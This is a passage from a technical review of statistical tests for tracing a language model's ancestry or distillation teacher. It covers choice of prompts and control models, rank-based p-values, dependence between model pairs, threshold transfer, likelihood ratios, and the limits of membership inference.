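Choosing prompts that separate the models well can reduce the number needed. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the candidate parents and controls from one another, giving extra weight to pairs that had been hard to separate so far. Average agreement fell from 33% to 6% between the pretrained models in Bench-B, and from 64% to 16% between the large and medium versions of GPT-2. About 250 of these prompts gave the same recall as 1,000 random ones.

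This can save a lot of money if each query to the suspect model costs money. However, each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the prompts are no longer independent and the usual guarantees for the p-values don't apply. Another method saved queries by dropping controls once they were clearly less similar to B, but it did much worse. On Bench-A, it cut the average number of prompts per model from 1,000 to 605, but recall fell from 86% to 63%.

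*Stemma* uses multiple-choice questions and selects them more strictly. It keeps a question only if the source model chooses the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options and clearly prefers that answer, and if an unrelated background model rarely chooses it. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, a fine-tuned version gave the same answer as the source on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

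An investigator who selects prompts this way shouldn't use the background model as a control afterwards. The selection removes questions on which that model agrees with the source, so its agreement will be artificially low. Other unrelated models would probably agree with the source more often on the same questions, so the baseline should come from models that weren't used in the selection.

How the investigator sends the prompts can matter even more than which prompts they use. *Stemma* compared several methods on 770 pairs of models, using each model's recommended interface. For many models, this was a chat template, which wraps the prompt in markers so that the model replies to it as a user's message. Given "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", a base model will probably continue the sentence, whereas a chat model may start a reply such as "It seems your sentence is incomplete".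 Their outputs can then differ on the first token even if one model is a fine-tune of the other.

In this setting, the test by Nikolić and colleagues scored a related pair higher than an unrelated pair 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 19.4% of related pairs. When every model received the raw text without a template, the test ranked the related pair higher 98.8% of the time. The interface affected *Stemma*'s own method much less. At the same false-positive rate, that method detected 87.8% of related pairs with the recommended interfaces and 89.8% with raw text.

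Many hosted chat services don't let users bypass the chat template. If the suspect runs on one of these, the investigator should at least use a chat template for A and the controls too. When the source was already instruction-tuned, both models used templates, and the older test ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 72.2% of the time. That is better than 55.6% but far below its results with raw text. A negative result from a chat service is therefore only weak evidence that the suspect doesn't descend from A.

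### Controls that are too different from the parent

The control models should resemble A in everything that could make B agree with A without descending from it. For a model that writes Python code and understands French, Nikolić and colleagues recommend using other French or Python models as controls, ideally ones that do both.

Suppose A and B are independent coding models and agree on 48% of 3,000 prompts. The controls are general chat models, and the closest agrees with B on 35%. The difference gives a z of about 10, so the test flags B. If the investigator adds a third coding model that agrees with B on 49%, the test no longer flags B, so the first result was evidence only that A and B are both coding models.

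Adding controls helps because each one is another chance to include a model that resembles B for reasons other than descent. Nikolić and colleagues repeated the benchmarks with random subsets of their control models. With four controls, precision was 55% on Bench-A and under 10% on Bench-B. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of models in Bench-B, which includes specialised medical and coding models for which four random controls are unlikely to provide a good baseline.

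Missing true parents probably explain much of the fall as well. Each benchmark uses the same pretrained models as possible parents and as controls, so a random set of four includes the true parent 40% of the time in Bench-A and 7% in Bench-B. When the parent is missing, the test can wrongly identify the closest remaining model as the parent. If the parent had always stayed in the comparison, removing other models could not have lowered its rank.

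*TokenPrint* reports a similar problem with a different similarity score. It ranked candidate bases for five models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models. The documented base was always among the top two but came first only once. With the base removed from the list, the closest remaining model was a relative from the same developer in all five cases. An investigator who left out the true base could easily have mistaken that relative for the parent.

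The test can therefore fail because B's real base isn't among the models compared. That base might be unreleased or unknown to the investigator. Controls from every well-known family reduce this risk but can't remove it.

### Controls that descend from the parent

A control can also be too close to A. Suppose B is a fine-tune of A and agrees with it on 62% of 3,000 prompts. One control, another fine-tune of A, agrees with B on 61%. The difference gives a z of only 0.8, so the test doesn't flag B. The result would be the same even if every other control agreed with B on only 35%, because A's agreement with B must be significantly higher than that of every control.

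Popular lists of pretrained models include some that descend from other models, which can make them unsuitable controls. Bench-B counts both Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B as pretrained, but Sailor's developers built it by training the Qwen model further. The two agree on 61% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pretrained models in that benchmark. Bench-B also counts DistilGPT2 as pretrained, though it was distilled from GPT-2. Bench-A includes the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2-3B. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) traced how the developer initialised Llama 3.2-3B by pruning (removing part of) the larger Llama 3.1-8B. Using the base or instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B as a control when testing for descent from Llama 3.1-8B could therefore hide a real derivative.

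Whether to exclude A's relatives from the controls depends on the claim. If the claim is that B comes from A's family, other fine-tunes of A or its base are bad controls because they belong to that family too. If the claim is that B comes from A and not directly from A's base P, the investigator needs P and other fine-tunes of P as controls, because otherwise a shared base could explain the result. An investigator could run the test once without the relatives and once with them. A match that passes only the first test would support a connection with the family but wouldn't identify the parent.

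Agreement between two models is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. If both models' weights are available, Li and colleagues' method can help by comparing them with a third model from the same family. Different fine-tunes of one parent usually move its weights in unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are at about a right angle, and the cosine of the angle between them is near 0. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly align, with a cosine of about 0.71 if both children moved equally far from the parent.

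The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. With one witness, this rule gave the right order for 95.3% of parent-child decisions. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder. Two siblings should both have high cosines, and a cut-off based on this was right 82.4% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of pair. The method needs a known family and directly comparable weights, so it can only be used after a test like that of Nikolić and colleagues.

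### Returning a set of possible ancestors

A model can have several ancestors. If one developer fine-tunes model A into B and another fine-tunes B into C, both A and B are ancestors of C. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that returns a "provenance set", which can contain one ancestor, several or none.

1. Send the same prompts to the suspect and all the candidates. Give each candidate a distance of 0 on a prompt if its next token matches the suspect's, and 1 if it doesn't.
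2. From each distance, subtract the average distance of all the candidates on that prompt. Average the results for each candidate and divide by the standard error.
3. Find the candidate with the lowest value, which is the one that stands out most as close to the suspect.
4. On each prompt separately, shuffle the distances among the candidates at random. Then repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shuffled data.
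5. Do this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the lowest value is at least as low as the real one.
6. If the p-value is at most 0.05, move the closest candidate into the provenance set and start again from step 2 with the rest. Otherwise stop.

For example, if only candidate X matches the suspect on some prompt, the shuffle is equally likely to give that match to X, Y or Z. Over many prompts, this removes any consistent advantage X has, so the shuffled data show how large a lead could arise by chance alone. Shuffling within each prompt also preserves the prompt's difficulty, so the test accounts for the pairing, which the plain z-test does not.

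The shuffle is valid only if the candidates are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of distances. The null hypothesis is that all candidates have the same average distance to the suspect. This doesn't guarantee that they are exchangeable, although the proof assumes it does. Suppose X and Y share a base and match the suspect on the same half of the prompts, while the unrelated Z matches on a random half. All three have the same average distance, but they aren't exchangeable, because X's and Y's distances rise and fall together from prompt to prompt while Z's varies independently.

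Unrelated models differ in their average distance from a suspect. In *TokenPrint*, the average similarity is 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship, 0.37 for models from successive generations by one developer, and 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data. If the candidates include the previous generation of the suspect's own line, the null hypothesis that they are all equally close on average will therefore be false, even if the suspect descends from none of them. Rejecting it shows only that some candidates are closer than others, which the investigator could have assumed from the start.

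Using many prompts makes this worse, and Qiu and colleagues normally used 100,000. Suppose ten independent candidates each match the suspect about half the time, and one leads the other nine by one percentage point. That lead is about six standard errors, so the method would almost certainly put that candidate in the set.

### What the guarantee covers

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set contains all true ancestors at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits how often the method misses an ancestor, but not how often it accuses an unrelated model. A method that always returned every candidate would satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't protect an innocent developer.

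Even the protection against missed ancestors covers only the candidates with the smallest average distance to the suspect, which the proof defines as the true ancestors. But the true parent wasn't the closest model for 7% of derived models in Bench-A and 11% in Bench-B. A more basic problem is that this definition normally excludes grandparents. Qiu and colleagues report that similarity falls with each generation, so a grandparent is normally further from the suspect than a parent is. The method may still find a grandparent, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

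A second theorem states that the set will contain the ancestors and nothing else if every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every other candidate by some margin. But this also requires the other candidates to be equally close to the suspect. If they aren't, then with enough prompts, one of them will still stand out after the method removes the true ancestors from the candidates, and the method will add it to the set too.

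The method did well when Qiu and colleagues tested it on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had an average of 2.1 members. On pairs from Bench-A, where each suspected parent was either true or false, precision was 99% and recall 92%, compared with 97% and 89% for the test by Nikolić and colleagues. Comparing the meanings of the predicted tokens, and not just whether the tokens match, raised recall to 96%.

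Qiu and colleagues also built groups of 100 suspects with an ancestor among the candidates and 100 without. Precision and recall both exceeded 97%, which implies that the method wrongly flagged at most about three of the 100 suspects without one. But the candidates that were not ancestors were a random sample, so few would have been close relatives of the suspect. For suspects with one ancestor or none, results worsened as the number of candidates grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger groups are more likely to include models from the same family that resemble the true source. An accuser's list of candidates would probably include such models even if it were short.

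The reported p-values averaged more than 0.85 when no candidate was an ancestor, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They would average about 0.5 if the null hypothesis were true and the test well calibrated. If unrelated candidates differ by even a percentage point, p-values based on 100,000 prompts should be close to zero. Because the theory doesn't explain the low number of false accusations, this experimental result may not carry over to other candidates.

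Qiu and colleagues suggest using the same p-value as a non-infringement score, where a high value counts as evidence that a model is original. But a high p-value only means that no candidate stands out from the rest. If every candidate is a close relative of the suspect's true parent, and all are about equally similar to the suspect, none will stand out and a copied model could get a high score.

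## How many control models are needed, and does a threshold carry over to new models?

A test against control models has two kinds of sampling error, because the investigator uses only some of the possible prompts and only some of the models that aren't B's parent. Adding prompts reduces only the first kind. The second depends on the number of unrelated models in the comparison, which is usually small.

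### Prompts and models as separate samples

Suppose that unrelated models agree with B on 58% of prompts on average, and that their true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. Kuditipudi and colleagues found roughly this average and spread when they compared ten unrelated models with pythia-1.4b. If $\sigma$ is the spread across models and $\mu$ the average rate, the measured score of one more unrelated model over $T$ prompts has a standard deviation of

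$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{T}}$$

| Prompts | Error from prompts | Spread across models | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the combined figure by less than 5%. If A agrees with B on 66% of prompts, A is eight points, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the average unrelated model, and about one unrelated model in 18 would score that high. With 100,000 prompts, that eight-point gap is more than 30 times its standard error over prompts. An investigator who reports only the gap relative to this standard error makes an unremarkable score look conclusive.

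### A p-value from ranks

The simplest way to allow for the choice of models is to rank them. If A isn't B's parent, and the controls resemble A in every other relevant way, then A is just one more unrelated model. In the language of the provenance-set test, A and the $m$ controls are exchangeable, so each of the $m+1$ models is equally likely to be closest to B. If $b$ controls score at least as high as A, the p-value is

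$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

*Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) includes a proof that such a p-value is valid for any exchangeable values, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, it falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. The values don't have to follow a bell curve. A tied control counts as having scored at least as high, which slightly favours the accused.

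| Controls | Lowest possible p-value | Controls that may match or beat A at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | significance is impossible |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 57 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 49 |

With 19 controls, a single undisclosed relative of A among them can block a correct finding, while with 99 the test can tolerate four. Extra controls therefore help even an investigator who only needs a p-value of 0.05.

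Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both counts. Many genetics programs computed $b/m$ instead, which is zero whenever no comparison value beats the observed one. With 20 controls and a cut-off of 0.05, an investigator using $b/m$ would flag A if at most one control beat it. But an unrelated A has a 2 in 21 chance of ranking first or second, so the false positive rate is 9.5%.

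The mistake is worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. A platform that screened 30,000 uploaded models against 1,000 controls would have the same problem. Even with 100 suspects, keeping the chance of any false accusation to 5% with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0005 or lower for each accusation, which takes at least 1,999 controls.

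Ranking is also valid only if nobody chose A because of its score. If an accuser tries ten possible parents, none of which is an actual parent, and reports the closest, that model will rank closer than all 19 controls 34% of the time.

Some published p-values are far smaller than a rank-based test can produce. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculated that the Pythia twins would get a p-value of about 0.00001 against ten unrelated controls, but the lowest possible rank-based value with ten controls is 1/11, or about 0.09. The 0.00001 figure comes from fitting a bell curve to the ten scores and extending it about four standard deviations from the average, far beyond any of the scores. A t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the average and spread from only ten models, gives about 0.002. That still assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and ten scores are too few to check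 the shape of its tail.

### Controls from the same family

Exchangeability fails if many of the controls are related to one another. The larger benchmark of Nikolić and colleagues uses 57 pretrained models as controls. They name the ten most popular, five of which are versions of GPT-2 or models that other developers built on it. Two more, Pythia and GPT-Neo, come from EleutherAI. Three of the five most similar pairs in the whole set consist of GPT-2 models and NVIDIA's version of the same design.

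Suppose that the 57 controls belong to 12 families of about equal size (Nikolić and colleagues don't count families). If one GPT-2 model agrees with B unusually often, the others probably will too. Statisticians express this as an effective number of controls:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the average family size, 4.75 in this case, and $\rho$ is the correlation between family members' scores with B.

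| Correlation within families | Effective number of controls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 |

The formula describes how precisely the controls estimate an average, so it is only a rough guide to ranks. In the extreme case where all members of a family have the same score, an unrelated A from a thirteenth family will beat every control with a probability of exactly 1/13, or 7.7%. But an investigator who counts 57 separate controls will report a p-value of 1/58, or 1.7%.

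A safer approach is to choose one model from each family at random before computing any scores. Another is to compare A's score with the highest score in each family, which makes a false accusation less likely but a real derivative harder to detect. Either way, the number of families limits how low the p-value can be. For example, the models that Li and colleagues tested come from only 16 families. If A belongs to one of them, 15 remain as controls, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. Even a large public collection may therefore be too small to reach significance at the usual 5% level by rank alone, and 99 unrelated families probably don't exist.

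### Pairs that share a model

Comparing every model with every other produces many pairs (190 for 20 models and 11,175 for 150), but the pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in many of them. If a model gives very conventional answers, they will often match those of all the others, which raises the score of every pair that includes it.

Social scientists call data about pairs dyadic. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a country that changes its leader, which affects its relations with every other country. An analyst who treats each of those relations as separate evidence counts one event many times.

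To see how much this matters, write the score of models $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is model $i$'s general tendency to agree with others and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. With $n$ models and $D = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{D}$$

The first term depends on the number of models. If $a$ and $e$ both have a variance of 1, as the corresponding terms do in the simulations by Aronow and colleagues, 190 pairs from 20 models estimate the average about as well as 15 independent pairs. The usual formula, which treats pairs as independent, would give a standard error 3.6 times too small for 20 models and ten times too small for 150, so the problem gets worse as the dataset grows. In the simulations, standard errors that ignored shared members greatly understated the uncertainty. Aronow and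 colleagues correct for this by adding a term for every two pairs with a member in common, but they consider the correction reliable only with about 50 to 100 units (here, models) or more.

Grouping repeated measurements of the same pair doesn't account for links between pairs that share a member. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) points out that it allows for a link between Japan's exports to the United States and American exports to Japan, but not between Japan's exports to the United States and to Canada. Similarly, an investigator who groups all the prompts for models A and B still ignores the link between A's score with B and A's score with C. Aronow and colleagues note that when countries are observed over many years, the number of countries matters more than the number of years. In model comparisons, the number of models likewise matters more than the number of prompts.

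The uncertainty in a false-positive rate also depends on whether the pairs are independent. When Li and colleagues reran the z-test over prompts, it wrongly flagged one of 2,400 pairs, which came from only 160 derivatives. If the pairs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be 0.2%. If all the pairs for one derivative gave the same result, the limit would be 3.4%, and if all the pairs from one family did, it would be 30%. Only one of the affected derivative's 15 pairs failed, so the dependence can't be complete and 30% is too high, but 0.2% is still too low.

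### Shuffling model names

A different question concerns a whole table of models. Suppose an investigator has similarity scores for all pairs among 50 models, and a second table of how many declared training datasets each pair shares. Do pairs that share more data also give more similar answers? The Mantel test, which biologists often use for tables of distances, works as follows:

1. Multiply each entry in the first table by the matching entry in the second, and add up the products.
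2. Shuffle the names of the models in one table, so that each model's whole row and column move together, and compute the sum again.
3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the rank of the original sum among the shuffled ones.

Because rows and columns move together, the shuffle preserves the dependence between pairs that share a model. But it assumes that the models are exchangeable, and Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, showed that the test can produce too many false positives when this kind of assumption fails. They simulated two unrelated quantities at 50 places on a map, with each quantity varying smoothly so that neighbouring places had similar values. A test at the 5% level should find a connection in 5% of such cases. With the smoothest variation they tried, it found one in 25% to 40% of cases, and with 200 places, in up to 55%.

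Shuffling scatters neighbouring places across the map, so the data no longer vary smoothly. Their sums then vary less than real sums would, which makes an ordinary result look extreme. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to control for geographical distance, had nearly the same fault. Guillot and Rousset also simulated a quantity at 196 real sites in Cameroon, with the spatial pattern of a parasitic worm infection but no connection to elevation. At the 5% level, the partial test wrongly linked this quantity to elevation in 27.5% of the simulations.

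They note that position on an evolutionary tree can have the same effect as position on a map. Model families form such a tree. Two Qwen models, for example, give similar answers and share datasets, but shuffling the model names separates them. The test could therefore easily find a link between shared data and similar answers when both only follow family lines. An investigator could instead shuffle whole families, if they are of similar size, but the number of families would again limit what the test can show.

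### Moving a threshold to new models

An investigator can set a threshold using models with known histories and apply it to new models, instead of ranking the candidates. Rawat and colleagues did this with their reference-checkpoint score to decide whether any candidate had taught a student.

One test for identifying a model's teacher uses the margin between the average scores of the two best candidates. This margin should be large if the true teacher is among the candidates. The threshold is the margin in the calibration data that gives the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A final detection also requires the margin to be significantly above the threshold on two sets of prompts, with the same teacher ranked first on both.

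They tested each of the 19 students they had trained twice on each of the two prompt sets, once with its true teacher on the list and once with that teacher removed, which gave 76 cases. Testing seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 the same way gave another 28. The correct answer is "distilled" in half the cases, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. The accuracies below come from comparing the margin with the threshold, without the significance test.

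| How they set the threshold | Where they applied it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| On all 76 controlled cases | The same 76 cases | 85.5% |
| Without one student base model | Students of that base | 82.9% |
| Without one teacher | Students of that teacher | 60.5% |
| On all 76 controlled cases | 28 public cases | 53.6% |
| On six public students | The seventh | 92.9% |

The threshold carried over well to new students of known teachers, but poorly to new teachers. On the public models, the controlled threshold of 0.067 gave the right answer in only 15 of 28 cases, one more than always giving the same answer would. Nearly all of the errors were probably false alarms. The only true-teacher margin that later fell below a refitted threshold was 0.105, which is still above 0.067, so the old threshold probably accepted R1 almost every time it was present. With only 15 correct answers, it must then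 also have accepted some other candidate almost every time R1 was absent. R1 taught all seven students, so the last row doesn't show whether the refitted threshold would work for another teacher.

The full detection rule gave these results on the controlled students:

| True teacher | Detected | False detections, base model held out | False detections, teacher held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
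| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

Rawat and colleagues suggest that the size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Students of the two reasoning models have large margins, while students of Llama have margins too small to detect. A threshold set without GPT-OSS is therefore too low for GPT-OSS's students. If GPT-OSS is missing from the list of candidate teachers, the gap between the remaining candidates can still exceed the threshold, and the method then identifies the wrong teacher.

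This explanation and the error rates are tentative because they are based on only three teachers. Even if the 19 students were independent, zero false detections would be compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and five false detections with a true rate of 9% to 51%. The students aren't independent, since they come from four base models and three teachers, and four of the five false detections involve one teacher.

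Jang and colleagues ran the same detector on 38 student models of their own, with the same three teachers. They propose a competing method, SCOUT, but their results show the same pattern.

| Method and students | Correct, base held out | Correct, teacher held out | False detections, base held out | False detections, teacher held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues' detector, mathematics | 75% | 57% | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
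| Rawat and colleagues' detector, conversation | 71% | 50% | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| SCOUT, mathematics | 97% | 76% | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 89% | 91% | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

With the best threshold chosen afterwards, the older detector's margins would have been enough to detect 13 of the mathematics students and 12 of the conversation students without any false detection. But an investigator with a new suspect doesn't know that threshold. SCOUT's scaling should make margins more comparable between teachers, but its accuracy on mathematics still fell by 21 points when the teacher was new.

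All the negative cases in both experiments are distilled students whose true teacher was missing from the candidate list. Neither experiment tested the detection rule on an undistilled model, so neither measured how often the rule would wrongly flag one. That rate could be lower than for distilled students, because an undistilled model hasn't moved towards any teacher, or higher, because ordinary instruction tuning may bring a model closer to one candidate than to the others. Jang and colleagues ran SCOUT on two undistilled Qwen models, but the method always had to select a candidate, so the results could not completely rule out distillation for either model.

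*Watermark Basins* (2026), which looks for a hidden pattern that the teacher's owner put into the teacher's answers, uses undistilled models as negatives. It counts 6,500 cases without distillation by pairing each of 100 versions of the pattern with 65 combinations of model and sampling temperature, which come from at most 43 models. If a method raised no false alarms in 6,500 independent cases, its true false-alarm rate would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence. For 43 independent models, the limit would be 6.7%.

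### The o1 character signal

Rawat and colleagues also looked for a habit of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use an unusual number of characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. They copied o1's answers, replacing each non-ASCII character with a code. They measured how much harder the coded copy was for a student to predict than the original, then subtracted the same difference for a reference checkpoint. A positive result means that the student has adapted to the non-ASCII characters more than the reference has.

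Four students trained on o1's answers were tested on 100 prompts. Their gaps ranged from 0.057 to 0.073, all with p-values below $10^{-15}$. The researchers then tested nine Llama and Gemma models that they didn't expect to have learned from o1.

| Control | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.037 | 0.00000000005 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-27B, base | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
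| Five other controls | −0.008 to 0.002 | 0.28 or more |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | −0.073 | 1.00 |

Three controls passed the significance test. An investigator who tested only Gemma-3-12B could have reported a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ as evidence that Google had distilled o1. The test only detects whether the gap differs from zero, which can happen for many reasons. Rawat and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the size of the gap, and describe the signal as a cue that isn't sufficient evidence by itself.

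The students' gaps are all higher than those of the nine controls, but the rank-based p-value is still 1/10. Counting the controls as two families, Llama and Gemma, instead of nine models raises it to 1/3. The smallest student gap is about two standard deviations above the controls' average. The controls' spread is wide mainly because of Gemma-2-9B, whose gap is as large as the largest student's but in the opposite direction. The four p-values below $10^{-15}$ do not reflect this variation between models.

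The controls also aren't well matched. Each student's reference was the same model just before training on o1's answers, but each control's reference was a model from an earlier generation, which differs from the control by much more than one round of training. Better controls were available, because Rawat and colleagues had already trained students from the same base models on answers from Llama and Qwen. Comparing the o1 students with these would show what learning from o1 adds to learning from any teacher.

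The choice of reference matters even more for public models. GPT-OSS-120B has a gap of 0.83 relative to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, but 0.32 relative to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek-R1 has a gap of 0.94 relative to an older DeepSeek base model. These gaps are several times larger than those of students trained directly on o1's answers, so some of the excess may come from the distance between the model and its reference. To check, an investigator would need controls with equally distant references, such as a recent Llama model compared with a first-generation one.

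### Error rates and base rates

An investigator can turn error rates into a likelihood ratio. The full rule of Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of 19 true teachers, or 68%, and with a new teacher it made false detections for 5 of 19 students, or 26%. The ratio is

$$\frac{13/19}{5/19} = 2.6$$

A detection is therefore 2.6 times as likely if the suspect's teacher is on the list as if it isn't. How likely a detection is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of similar suspects whose teacher really is on the list. If the base rate is 20%, then 200 of 1,000 suspects have their teacher on the list. The rule reports a detection for about 137 of those 200 and about 211 of the other 800, so 137 of the 348 detections are correct, or 39%.

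The rule had no false detections in 19 cases when the teacher was already in the calibration data, but its true false-positive rate may be above zero. At 15%, the upper limit for that result, the likelihood ratio would be 4.7.

| Probability before the test | After a detection, ratio 2.6 | After a detection, ratio 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 39% | 54% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |

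A failure to detect is also weak evidence. It happened for 6 of 19 students when the teacher was on the list and 14 of 19 when it was not. This ratio of 0.43 lowers a 20% probability that the teacher is on the list to about 10%.

A single ratio also hides differences between teachers. The ratio would be 1.5 for GPT-OSS, because the rule detected all six students but also made four false detections, and 6 for Qwen. Both figures are imprecise because each is based on six students, but an investigator should still use results for teachers like the alleged one where possible.

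The prior probability should come from evidence other than the test, such as access records. If the accuser suspected the model because its answers looked like the teacher's, using that resemblance to set the prior and the similarity score to calculate the likelihood ratio would count much of the same evidence twice.

### The relevant population

Forensic scientists face the same problem when they compare a trace from a crime with a suspect. They use the term "relevant population" for the people who might have left the trace if the suspect didn't. Suppose a threatening caller has an accent found in 1% of the country but 40% of the town where the call was made, and a suspect from that town has the same accent. The match has a likelihood ratio of 100 if the relevant population is the whole country, but only 2.5 if it is the town. The town is the right choice if other evidence shows that the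 caller came from there.

Some methods for tracing teachers have a similar origin. Jang and colleagues adapted SCOUT's adjustment from speaker verification and stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, where analysts compare a sample with a reference population. But SCOUT's reference population is the other candidate teachers, which are mostly large finished models, and the relevant comparison for a suspected student is with students that did not learn from the teacher.

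For a claim that B learned from A, the relevant population is the models that could have B's known history without having learned from A. If everyone accepts that B is a 2026 reasoning model built on a particular Qwen base, the population includes other reasoning models built on that base but excludes most models on Hugging Face. Suppose that 70% of models that learned from A reach B's similarity score, compared with 1% of all downloadable models and 20% of reasoning models with B's base. The likelihood ratio is 70 when the comparison is with all downloadable models and 3.5 when it is with reasoning models that share B's base. The prior has to refer to the same population as the ratio, so an investigator can't combine the small share of all downloadable models that learned from A with a ratio calculated for reasoning models.

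The investigator should define the population using facts that don't depend on the disputed score, such as release date, base model, size, and the kind of training the developer has documented, including any use of public collections of A's answers.

A narrow definition may leave few models to compare. If only five public models match B's history, the lowest possible rank p-value is 1/6. An investigator could plausibly train 19 or even 99 controls from a small base, since Rawat and colleagues needed about 1,000 answers and two data-centre GPUs for each of their students. But those controls should have many different teachers and training recipes, because 99 students of the same three teachers would give little more information about an unfamiliar teacher than three students would.

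## Can the null distribution be known exactly?

Even well-matched controls only approximate what B would have been like without A. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that for a large commercial model, no such approximation can justify an estimate of the false-positive rate. But the paper also says that an investigator can calculate the rate without any control models if A's developer made and recorded a random choice that could reach B only through A.

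### The missing model

Zhang and colleagues are concerned with authors who want to prove that a developer trained on their text. The usual method, membership inference, checks whether the model finds the text suspiciously predictable. Let $x$ be the text, $D_0$ the developer's training set without it, and $T(f,x)$ a score that leads to an accusation if it falls in a range $S$. The false-positive rate is

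$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

The probability is taken over all the models $f$ that the developer might have produced by training on $D_0$. To estimate it, an investigator would have to train many such models. But outsiders don't know what else is in $D_0$ or how the developer trained, and even if they did, they couldn't afford to repeat a large training run dozens of times.

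Researchers usually keep the one existing model and test it on other texts that it can't have been trained on. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose that half of the models trained without $x$ predict it well by chance in training, but all of them predict the other texts poorly. Testing on the other texts would then give an estimated false-positive rate of zero, while the true rate is 50%.

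Tests with control models make a similar substitution. They keep B fixed and replace A with other models, so they measure how often B resembles models it doesn't descend from. An accused developer would care more about how often models like B, built without A, resemble A. Date controls also have a counterpart in the paper. Texts written after a model's training cut-off can't have been in its training data, but they differ from older texts in topic and style. Similarly, models that predate a teacher can't descend from it, but they are weaker.

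The argument applies more strongly to some claims of descent than to others. If the alleged distillation was a short round of fine-tuning on a known base, an investigator can realistically train dozens of students without A's answers. The resulting rate estimates the right quantity, though it still depends on guesses about the developer's recipe. If A's answers allegedly entered B's pretraining data, the argument applies in full. For derivation, the missing model is hard even to define. A fine-tune of A can't exist without A's weights, so the null hypothesis has to specify which other base the developer would have used.

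Publishing a text can also make it more predictable to models that never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published a book about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of articles about him. Users' posts can likewise expose a model to A's outputs indirectly and distort the result of a test for descent.

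### Randomness on record

Suppose instead that a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it, in a place where no reader will notice or quote it. A model that never trained on the article has no reason to find that number more predictable than any other. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible numbers, and the newspaper accuses a developer only when the true number is among the $k$ most predictable, then

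$$\mathrm{FPR}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If a model is independent of the draw, the drawn number is among the model's top $k$ with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$, because at most $k$ of the $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible numbers can be in its top $k$. With a billion possible numbers and $k = 1{,}000$, that probability is at most one in a million. The bound holds for every such model the developer might have trained, so nobody needs to train the ones the developer didn't.

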